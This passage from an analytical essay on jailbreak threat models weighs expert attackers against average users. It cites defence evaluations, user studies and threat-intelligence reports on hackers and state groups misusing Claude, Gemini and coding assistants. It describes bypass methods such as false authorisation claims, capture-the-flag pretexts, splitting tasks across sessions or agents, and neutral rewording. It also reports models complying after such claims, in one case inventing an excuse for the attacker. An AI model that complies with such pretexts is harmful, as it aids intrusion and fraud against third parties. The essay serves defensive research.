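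The idea of a single "strongest attacker" is also doubtful. In automated tests, CYGNET looked more robust than the circuit-breaker defence that Li and colleagues tested, but human testers broke CYGNET more often, 70% of the time compared with 52%. A developer relying on the automated tests would have chosen the defence that did worse against people. Attackers differ in their strengths as well as their overall skill, so a defence that stops one skilled attacker may not stop another, or a less skilled one who tries something different.

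Subject to the problems above, a system's success against an expert is also some evidence about how it will handle the average user, but its failure is almost none. PIGuard, for example, let through 71% of the adaptive attacks in the table above but none of the fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues themselves describe detectors as useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Expert attackers have beaten most of the systems they have seriously tried to beat, so a system will often fail a worst-case test, which leaves open how well it protects against everyone else.

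The obvious fix is to require the expert to try simple attacks first. Plain requests take almost no effort to test, and including them brings the test closer to covering the larger set of attacks. Testers would also have to check how much a defence hurts legitimate users, since a product that refused nearly everything would stop every attacker but nobody would want it. An assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard, the detector that held up best.

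### Can anyone measure the worst case?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that research on worst-case attacks is making progress. Their position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (first titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*), begins with image classifiers. Researchers in that field had a precise goal and a precise limit on how far an attacker could alter a picture, yet the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

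Language models are harder to test than image models. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so testers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. The judge can be wrong, and attackers may be able to fool it. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. There is no agreed limit on what the attacker may type. The mathematical methods that reliably find the worst alteration to an image work badly on text, and people still find many of the best attacks by hand. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

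A published "worst case" is only the worst case that somebody managed to find. Supporters of worst-case testing can accept this and still defend the practice, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever later tests find. Nasr and colleagues say that a good evaluation tries hard to break a defence and fails, which is evidence of robustness but not proof. This seems right, but it makes a low attack success rate much less informative than a high one. The 2% figure for MetaSecAlign was accurate for the attacks its creators used, but it provided very little information about attacks they hadn't thought of.

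Another reply is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than errors in image recognition, because an image classifier must give the right label in each context, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in all contexts. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that each look harmless. A developer would still have to define which outputs to prohibit.

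The most important dispute is whether an unattainable standard is useful. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they say this is progress on average-case failures and that the worst case has barely improved. They also say rare successes become more dangerous as models become more capable. Their argument supports the focus on sophisticated attackers but also undermines confidence in the tests.

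However, their all-or-nothing standard may hide real improvements. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs far more for some leading models than for others. None of these models is known to be secure against an attacker with unlimited resources, but the difference in cost would matter to almost any actual attacker. Researchers can therefore assume a skilled attacker with limited resources.

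Much of the improvement in commercial systems comes from layers of safeguards whose details companies keep secret. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but worry that the secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them properly. Kerckhoffs's principle supports this worry. Nasr and colleagues therefore want companies to give their human red teams the details of every defence in the system, which would allow a realistic worst-case test without making those details public.

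### What another bypass adds

Even if worst-case testing is worthwhile, much of the research on new attacks may not be. Javier Rando makes this complaint in *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* (2025), a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. He compares the field to the competition among research groups for the best score on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. He says many jailbreak papers exploit a known weakness slightly more effectively, perhaps raising the success rate by five percentage points. As evidence that these gains are unimportant, he observes that researchers still test robustness with an early automated attack rather than its marginally better successors.

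Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than fits there. After a well-known article explained how to exploit the flaw, researchers did not write hundreds of papers on small variations. The valuable work was in finding fundamentally different ways to exploit it or defend against it. He would like jailbreak researchers to break defences whose creators claim they are robust, look for new kinds of vulnerability, and examine new types of system, such as agents and models that accept several kinds of input. He sees little point in showing that a small change to an attack gets around the latest patch, because everyone already knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

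The post includes objections from some of his colleagues. One was that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so each will think theirs is the exception. Rando accepts this and recommends asking outsiders early in a project. Another was that incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks the same people could learn as much from more promising problems.

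Rando's complaint is compatible with assuming a sophisticated attacker. The papers he prefers need that assumption, because a defence claimed to be robust should face a serious attempt to break it. Nasr and colleagues showed that twelve defences were much weaker than published tests had implied. The study added little novelty, since they deliberately used existing attack ideas and noticed no completely new strategy among those their automated search found. But the result concerns how to evaluate defences, so it would apply to future ones too.

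A new bypass can also be more useful to a developer than to a scientist. The company whose model is vulnerable can block it and check its logs for earlier uses, even if researchers learn nothing general from it. This is a good reason to report the bypass to the company, but a fairly weak reason to write a paper about it.

### Would a capable attacker bother?

Another objection is that highly capable attackers don't need to jailbreak commercial products. Van hamme argues in *Jailbreaking*, an undated post on a security company's blog, that attackers choose the easiest method. They can download an open-weight model whose refusal behaviour someone has already removed and use it indefinitely, whereas prompts that get past a commercial model's safeguards need constant revision as the developer responds. If he is right, researchers who assume an expert is attacking a commercial chatbot are preparing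 for someone who will usually use an open-weight model instead.

The argument depends on how well an open model can do the attacker's task. An attacker who needs something only the best commercial models can do can't get it by modifying a weaker one. Some well-resourced attackers do use commercial products. According to Anthropic, cited in the New York Times report, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to infiltrate about 30 companies and government agencies. Van hamme himself expects safeguards to become more important as models become more capable. His objection is therefore weaker the more a developer's model can do that free ones can't.

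## Why assume an average user?

The case for assuming an average user also starts from Van hamme's claim that attackers choose the easiest method. If a plain request or a copied prompt works, few people will spend weeks searching for something better, so researchers who study only elaborate attacks are preparing for a rare event. Average users also far outnumber experts, and tests designed around experts can miss failures that anyone might run into.

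The argument for assuming an average user began as a complaint about unrealistic threat models, several years before chatbots became popular. But a realistic attacker isn't necessarily an average user. Professional spammers, for example, are numerous and skilled. Showing that average users are a realistic threat takes evidence about what people have to do to get past a language model's safeguards, and that evidence is more recent and less complete.

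### The knocked-over stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised research on image classifiers in which an attacker may change a picture only slightly. They found this rule in well over fifty recent papers on defences, which claimed or implied that the defences made real systems more secure. Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but didn't find a convincing one.

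One common example in those papers was a stop sign that looks normal to people but that a self-driving car misreads. Making such a sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not fool the car in practice. An attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs even if no one ever attacks one.

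People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches are another example. To evade software that detects copyrighted video, they crop the picture or film a television screen. The result looks obviously different from the original, but their viewers don't mind. The usual threat model assumed attackers had more technical skill than these people need and less freedom to alter the video than they have.

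Assuming a realistic attacker can mean assuming a stronger one in some respects. A defence that withstands every tiny change to a picture may do nothing against someone who crops it. Similarly, a chatbot defence that withstands slight changes to a particular prompt may do nothing against users who can write whatever they like.

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that some real attackers are sophisticated, such as malware writers who encrypt their programs and randomise parts of them to avoid detection. They also accepted that researchers might study tiny changes for reasons unrelated to security. But they insisted that anyone who claims to improve security should describe at least one plausible situation in which the assumed attacker would exist. Much research on sophisticated jailbreaks could meet this demand, since a criminal group that wants help with ransomware is plausible. It is harder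 to justify an attacker who has full access to a commercial model's internals but can only add a string of characters to a fixed request.

### Attackers try cheap methods first

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. Many of the algorithmic attacks in academic papers depend on gradients, which attackers use to work out how to alter an input to change a model's output most. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that anyone had traced to such an attack.

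Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose software uses machine learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined some of the others by hand and found tricks that had been known for decades, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

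This is suggestive, but the sample contained only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. Pages from more sophisticated attacks might be missing because the detector confidently classified them as safe. Apruzzese and colleagues can't yet prove that real attackers compute gradients, but they concede it's possible. Phishing is also a different task from jailbreaking, so records of how criminals use chatbots would be more direct evidence.

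Apruzzese and colleagues also complained that researchers measure the effort behind an attack badly. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, teams tried to use as few queries as possible. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The team that came third used 608 and submitted first. Counting queries makes the winner's attack look easier, although it may have taken far more of the team's time. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

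An attacker's choice of method can be written as a simple rule. If the answer is worth V to the attacker, and a method costs C and succeeds with probability p, then the method is worth trying when:

p × V > C

Suppose a fraudster would gain $200 from a forbidden answer. Trying simple prompts costs $10 of the fraudster's time and works 30% of the time, for an expected profit of $50. An automated search costs $300 and works 95% of the time, for an expected loss of $110. The fraudster will use simple prompts or nothing. A criminal group that would gain $100,000 should also try simple prompts first, because they might save it $300, but it should pay for the search if they fail. (These figures are invented.)

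The first few attempts by the fraudster and the group would look the same. Evidence that most attackers use simple methods therefore doesn't show how many would do more if they had to. If the developer reduced the success rate of simple prompts to 1%, the fraudster would expect to lose $8 and would give up, while the group would move on to the search.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's AI red team, similarly say in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that most models can be jailbroken with few resources, which is why real attackers usually don't bother with more demanding attacks. Attackers' methods could therefore change as models become harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's estimates suggest that this has begun to happen, since finding a universal jailbreak already takes far more resources for some models than for others. People who succeed against the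 better-defended models will probably be more skilled or better funded than those who succeed against the others.

The realism argument therefore supports assuming different attackers for different models, and a developer can't settle the question once by looking at what attackers did last year. The average user is still relevant to a well-defended model, because the developer only knows that simple attacks fail if someone keeps testing them.

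### What tests designed for experts can miss

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. In one operation, a model that accepted text and images usually refused text requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. Gradient-based attacks also typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give outsiders.

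Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques first and attacking the whole product rather than the model alone. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise complain that researchers often study models in isolation when companies use them as parts of larger systems. The rest of the system can favour unsophisticated attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, whose first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. Safeguards like these could stop an automated search more readily than a person typing a few prompts by hand.

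Microsoft's operators are professionals, however, so their success with a simple technique doesn't show that an ordinary user would think of it. Some of their operations were simple only in that they involved no gradients. In one, the team found out which internal functions a product used, hid instructions in material the product would read, and used the resulting program to extract private data. Each prompt was handwritten, but few average users could have planned the attack.

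The case for assuming an average user is stronger for failures that require no attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish a user who deliberately gets around safeguards from one who triggers harmful content by accident. They think the accident is probably worse, even if the content is identical, and that most safety research overlooks it. They tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm. To look for gender stereotypes, they also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, generated 50 images per prompt, and recorded the genders by hand.

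None of these users has jailbroken anything, by the definitions most jailbreak researchers use. Someone who accepts the argument from realism may therefore conclude that researchers should spend less time on jailbreaks. That could well be right for a company whose customers mainly want help with writing or office work. The conclusion is less convincing for a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon, because the developer already intends the model to refuse, and the remaining danger comes from people who won't accept the refusal.

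Testing weaker attackers can also expose mistakes in tests of stronger ones. A stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so a defence should never appear to perform better against the stronger one. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported such results, including higher robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model than against attackers with none. They call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the test was incomplete, for instance because the supposedly stronger attack got stuck. A jailbreak researcher who finds that plain requests work better than an elaborate attack should draw the same conclusion.

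### Accidents and casual adversaries

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar give a different reason to focus on ordinary users in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. They argue that alignment works well against accidents, fairly well against casual adversaries and hardly at all against anyone with skill or money. By "model alignment" they mean methods that change the model itself, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they would rate highly.

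On accidents, they point out that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could already do many of the things people later used ChatGPT for. The main obstacle to releasing it to the public was that it repeated offensive stereotypes unprovoked. Human feedback largely fixed this, which in their view made ChatGPT possible as a product. People could still jailbreak ChatGPT, but only on purpose.

Casual adversaries are ordinary users who occasionally do something harmful, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. They rely on products and lack the time or expertise to install and modify an open-weight model, so the company that runs the product can monitor them, restrict its settings and ban accounts. These measures don't have to work every time, and alignment makes them more effective by increasing the effort it takes to misuse the product.

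Narayanan and colleagues consider alignment pointless against stronger adversaries. A government can train its own model, and a scammer or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusal behaviour from an open one. They conclude that society should assume unaligned models will exist and protect what these adversaries would attack, such as social media and software. On this view, refusal training was never going to stop experts, so we learn little from a paper showing that they can defeat it.

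The argument is persuasive for scams and disinformation, which don't require the best models, but weaker for tasks that only the best commercial models can do. The previous section noted the same weakness in Van hamme's similar claim. Narayanan and colleagues also leave out separate models that filter inputs and outputs, which are a major part of current safeguards. Anthropic relies heavily on such classifiers for Fable 5. An attacker has to spend thousands of dollars on a search, which is evidence that safeguards can make some difference to people with a budget, even if refusal training alone can't.

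Narayanan and colleagues compare chatbot safeguards to social media moderation, where single failures usually do little damage but many can add up. They contrast this with software security, where one failure can be catastrophic. The comparison to moderation fits a chatbot that writes insults. They accept that it doesn't fit an assistant with access to someone's email, and that it may stop fitting other systems as AI gains autonomy and people use it for more consequential things. Whether to assume an average user or a sophisticated attacker depends heavily on which comparison fits the system.

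Another reason to assume an average user is that there are so many ordinary users. Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests that attempted bypasses are common among them, and expert attackers are surely far rarer. But respondents often wanted entertainment, so the number who attempt a bypass is much larger than the number who would cause harm.

### Software that imitates an untrained user

Researchers have tested whether ordinary conversation can defeat a chatbot's safeguards, but in some prominent studies software wrote the prompts. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) drew on decades of social science to compile a list of persuasion techniques and used it to generate persuasive versions of harmful requests automatically. The attack success rate was above 92% on Llama-2 7b Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The more advanced models were more susceptible, possibly because they process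 persuasive language better.

These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The study shows that a readable, persuasive prompt could work at the time, but a program applying a research-based list of techniques may be much more persuasive than a typical person. It also found that defences designed for persuasive prompts helped against other kinds of attack, so work on everyday methods may sometimes protect against technical ones too.

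In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) imitated ordinary use more closely. They noticed that people in real chat logs ask follow-up questions and write in many languages, so they built software that splits a harmful request into smaller, harmless-looking questions, asks each in six languages, translates the answers into English and combines the best ones. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two open-weight models, using four sets of harmful requests.

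On GPT-4o, the average attack success rate rose from 9.2% for direct requests to 55.5%. It rose by about 30 percentage points on one open-weight model and 23 on the other. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would respond.

Few people would ask everything in six languages, and the software also used two specially trained models to pick the best answers, but most of the improvement didn't depend on these features. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the full method succeeded on 56% of requests, compared with 49.5% when the software picked answers at random and 43% when it used only English. Using six languages without splitting the request succeeded only 11.5% of the time. Splitting the request was therefore the most important step, and a patient person could do that without technical knowledge.

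Chan and colleagues give good evidence that a simple jailbreak method can work, but much weaker evidence about how often average users would find it. Although they found examples of multi-step and non-English misuse in real logs, someone who asks a harmful question in Spanish may do so because they speak Spanish, not to get around a model's safeguards.

### Does the answer help anyone?

Chan and colleagues also wanted to know whether a successful jailbreak gives an untrained person anything useful. They took ten harmful answers and had a language model produce 16 versions of each, with different combinations of four qualities. Twenty people then judged how harmful the 160 versions were. Informativeness (relevant and meaningful detail) affected their judgements most, followed by actionability (clear steps a person could follow). Coherence and conciseness made almost no difference.

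They combined the two important qualities into a measure called HarmScore. If the model refuses, the score is zero. Otherwise:

HarmScore = √(actionability × informativeness)

Each quality has a score between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0.9 for actionability and 0.1 for informativeness gets a HarmScore of 0.3, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. The formula penalises an answer with clear steps but little relevant content, or the reverse. On GPT-4o, Speak Easy raised the average HarmScore from 0.180 for direct requests to 0.759.

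To check the measure, 27 graduate students labelled 360 responses as harmful or not. Measuring usefulness is a sound idea, but HarmScore's correlation with their labels was 0.726, almost the same as the 0.723 from simply asking GPT-4o whether the attack had worked. HarmScore did better on requests for instructions, such as those about chemicals, and worse on misinformation, since a fake news article can be harmful without telling the reader to do anything.

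A more serious problem for dangerous instructions is that Chan and colleagues prioritized the relevance of information over its correctness, so a detailed, confident and wrong recipe could get a high score.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbroken models still give correct answers. Because it is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb would work, they trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and then jailbroke the models. Across eight jailbreaks and five benchmarks, the models' answers were consistently less useful after a jailbreak, a loss they call the jailbreak tax. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals to answer mathematics questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

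The tax is a reason not to count every successful bypass as a harm, whoever the attacker is, but it probably hurts average users more. An expert in the subject can spot a wrong answer and correct it or ask again, while a novice may waste weeks on it. The tax may also be smaller for some simple methods, such as splitting a request into ordinary questions. The model might answer each question as well as it normally would, but we can't determine this from Chan and colleagues' measure.

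For other kinds of harm, accuracy matters much less. A harassing message doesn't need to contain correct information, and a fake news story is false by design. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the more extreme example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. The usefulness objection to assuming an average user is therefore weak for such content.

### When real people try

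*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the 92-person user study that Inie and colleagues cite. The researchers recruited participants through social media and word of mouth, and all of them had used ChatGPT before. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The half who rated themselves 5 or below counted as novices, and the rest counted as experts.

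Each participant had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Yu and colleagues explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked, stop whenever they wanted, and received a $15 gift card afterwards. Half of the novices and half of the experts could also ask ChatGPT for help designing their prompts.

Of the 46 novices, 39 started by typing the request directly, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. Direct requests failed every time. Nearly half of the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, and these failed too. Novices did better when they disguised their purpose. Some claimed that the story would protect people from harm, and every participant who took this approach got at least one detailed answer.

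Experts still obtained detailed answers more often than novices and tended to succeed in more than one way, while some novices never got past a refusal. Experts mostly borrowed from well-known jailbreaks, whereas novices disguised their requests in more varied ways, perhaps because they knew fewer existing prompts to copy. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

This is much better evidence about average users than an automated attack, because untrained people bypassed the refusals themselves. But the model is several generations old, and the task was a single request whose answer takes no specialist knowledge to use or judge. The participants also knew that a bypass was possible and that the researchers wanted them to find one. Someone who gets an unexpected refusal at home might give up sooner.

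The study also gives reason to doubt that average users only make plain requests. Plain requests always failed, but users who improvised a little often succeeded. A benchmark that simulated each novice with one direct question would have scored the model as perfectly safe on this request, even though many of the people it was meant to represent could get the answer within a session.

### Novices and biology

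*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little biological training on more consequential tasks. It compared those who could use language models with those who could use only the internet. The tasks came from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, and participants worked on a computer rather than in a laboratory. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

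Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47 participants with a scientific or technical background and some programming experience mostly did one coding task each, with or without the models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and participants could compare answers from several of them.

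Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and those with access did better than those without on seven of the eight benchmarks. On a test of practical virology, novices with the models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts using the internet. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did against them. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that many participants didn't know how to use them well.

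The most important result for safeguards is that 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The study's summary makes the stronger claim that they "reported little difficulty". Zhang and colleagues analysed mostly free-text responses, partly by using language models to label them. A participant who never mentioned safeguards would presumably be counted in the 89.6%, even if they had never tried to bypass one.

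Many participants may not have needed a jailbreak. Some questions came from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which test scientific and academic knowledge, and a student could legitimately ask similar ones. If a model answered such a question as typed, the developer may have decided to allow it. That decision could be wrong, but a more robust classifier would still let the question through unless the developer also changed which requests are forbidden. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques barely mitigate dangerous use. The study can't fully support this, because it had no comparison group using the same models without safeguards.

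"Novice" here also means a novice in biology. Some participants had experience with prompt engineering or evaluating language models, and Zhang and colleagues report that they included expert red teamers. Like the teenager in the earlier example, these people had more bypass skill than domain skill. The study is therefore better evidence about people who don't know biology than about people who don't know how to handle a chatbot.

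The study's models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under a stricter safety designation, became available halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it. Developers have since added safeguards, such as Fable 5's classifiers, so participants in a similar study today might have much more difficulty, especially with biology. Neither this study nor the one by Yu and colleagues asked untrained people to get a leading 2026 model to provide something it was meant to refuse.

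Even when novices get answers, they may not know which ones to trust. Participants who had used the models and said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average. Zhang and colleagues also observed that a refusal was often less of an obstacle than a plausible but wrong answer. People recognise a refusal and look for another route, while a wrong answer can send them in the wrong direction with more confidence. (A developer who made a model mislead people deliberately would risk misleading legitimate researchers as well.)

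Better scores on computer-based tasks do not necessarily carry over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which access to models did not improve novices' completion of the main set of tasks, although few novices completed it with or without access. For biological weapons, then, there is considerably stronger evidence that average users can get answers than that they can do much with them.

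## How do people who misuse AI systems get past safeguards?

Experiments can show that a simple method works, but not whether people who misuse AI choose it. Better evidence comes from security researchers who have found attackers' prompts and from AI companies that investigate misuse of their own products. Most of this evidence concerns hacking, fraud and propaganda. Many of the people in these records are skilled at these activities, but few seem to have needed special skill at jailbreaking.

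### Prompt logs that hackers left exposed

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people who had used AI for hacking and fraud. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save these logs on the user's computer. The hackers had accidentally put theirs online through their own security mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

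Talos found that people usually told the model they had permission, and it complied, often without requiring proof. Some claimed to own the computers they were attacking. Others described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking as a game, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its software. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other technical tricks.

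Other methods took more planning. Some people split a project across several sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, wrote into the assistant's persistent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so he didn't have to repeat the claim in each session. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* treats splitting as the main finding, while Talos puts more weight on claims of permission. Talos doesn't count the people, logs or bypasses in its collection, so nobody can calculate what share relied on each method.

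The people in the logs varied widely in skill. One, who understood little about programming, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic and claimed to be testing protection for a home network. The model built a basic version before it began to object. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic, but had to argue with the model over each further change.

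Another operator was experienced at sending bulk email but much less so at writing software. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up. He then claimed the addresses came from a service he used to run, and the model withdrew its objection. It even made up an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted his story.

The most capable operators built Hephaestus, a toolkit that can break into an organisation's systems without human help. It divides the attack among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, none of which receives the whole plan, and its instructions use neutral verbs instead of obviously malicious ones. Talos found almost no sign that the models refused. Building such a system takes a lot of engineering skill, but the bypass itself consists of splitting up the work and choosing neutral words.

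Claiming to have permission didn't always work. In one set of 64 sessions, a model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation and declined to create a fake form for stealing passwords, but in other sessions it complied after the user said "it's my own site". A Spanish-speaking hacker spent a long time trying to persuade one model, then switched to another that had no safeguards and did the work. This supports Van hamme's claim that attackers choose the easiest method, which may not involve a jailbreak.

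Some of the accepted claims in the logs may also have been true, in which case they weren't bypasses. One user had recorded the rules of a real bug-bounty programme, including which systems were off limits, and Talos thought this was probably a legitimate researcher. In several other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the user was working for a client or had invented one.

### State-backed groups on Gemini

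Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found little sign that government-backed groups use more elaborate jailbreaks than most criminals, even though they have more money and expertise. Google's threat-intelligence group examined how the hacking groups and propaganda operations it tracks had used the Gemini web application. Hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used it, mainly for tasks such as coding, research and translation.

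In a handful of cases, the groups pasted in jailbreak prompts from the internet and added a short request, such as one for ransomware. Others reworded a refused prompt or sent it again unchanged. One group got only part of what it wanted with a public prompt, tried a second one, was refused again and abandoned the session. Google says that all these attempts failed and that it saw no "original or persistent attempts" to attack the model. The groups may not have tried harder because Gemini already helped with much of their routine work.

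By November 2025, some groups were having more success with stories tailored to their requests. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. Gemini refused. The group then presented the question as part of a capture-the-flag contest, got useful information, and reused the story for other requests. An Iranian group claimed to be a student working on a final project after Gemini refused its requests. Google points out that the contest questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

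Invented identities remained common in 2026. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool, and another that used Gemini several days a week but couldn't get it to create forbidden tools. The May edition (2026) calls these false identities "a simple form of prompt injection".

The groups could be persistent. A North Korean group sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked, but Google doesn't say that the group used these prompts to get past refusals.

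In Google's reports, the largest attempt to get around a restriction had a commercial purpose. Somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to train another model to imitate it. Google says it recognised the attack in real time. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers, and hasn't seen any from the hacking groups it tracks. People will evidently put great effort into extracting something from a model if it is valuable enough to them.

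Attackers also put considerable effort into getting and keeping access. In the May edition, Google describes automated systems that register new accounts, exploit free trials and hide who is using a model. Some people in the Talos logs appeared to use stolen business accounts. These methods weaken account bans and usage limits but don't change the model's answers, so a test of prompts alone would miss them.

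### GTG-1002 and other operations on Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest public account of how a well-resourced attacker got past a commercial model's safeguards. The attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, that tried to infiltrate about 30 organisations in 2025. The group's operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Their software then broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude.

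Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and the group broke into a handful of its targets. But the bypass didn't get the group past every safeguard. The volume of activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

The case is better evidence that skilled hackers can manage without an exotic jailbreak than that unskilled people could have done the same. Anybody could tell Claude the same story, but the story was only part of the method. An average user who told it might get help with one task and not know how to combine it with the others. Anthropic also refers to "carefully crafted prompts" but hasn't published them, so outsiders can't judge how much skill the wording took or how many versions Claude refused.

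*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a much larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill was part of the score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. Differences in skill therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared).

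GTG-1002 received the maximum score, although it used no more hacking techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how it linked these techniques into an operation that Claude could run largely on its own. The correlation might differ among all users, since the sample includes only people whom Anthropic had caught and whose activities it knew in some detail.

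The study also doesn't report how people got past Claude's safeguards. Its largest category of activity, "defense evasion", appeared in 84% of the accounts, but this refers to hiding from the victim's security systems, so the figure doesn't measure how many users jailbroke Claude.

Later cases make it harder to infer an attacker's skill from the results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account, to run the campaign for a month. Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated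 attackers", but this refers to hacking skill, and attackers may still need skill to get past an AI system's safeguards.

The same publication describes a user in a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic who got past some objections with simple rewording. When Claude objected to scoring journalists on their political loyalty, the user gave the criteria neutral names and was able to continue. Rewording was not enough for a more dangerous request, which was to identify real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user had to settle for accusations from anonymous sources.

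OpenAI (2025) reported a similar case in its October update, *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI*. When ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code from a group of Russian-speaking users, they instead asked for harmless-looking components that they could assemble themselves. This again required some programming knowledge, because they had to know which components to ask for.

### What people share and sell

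Collections of shared prompts give an idea of what people could have copied. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them had an attack success rate of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. A few people put in sustained work, with 28 accounts refining prompts over more than 100 days. Developers have since replaced both models, so these success rates don't describe current systems.

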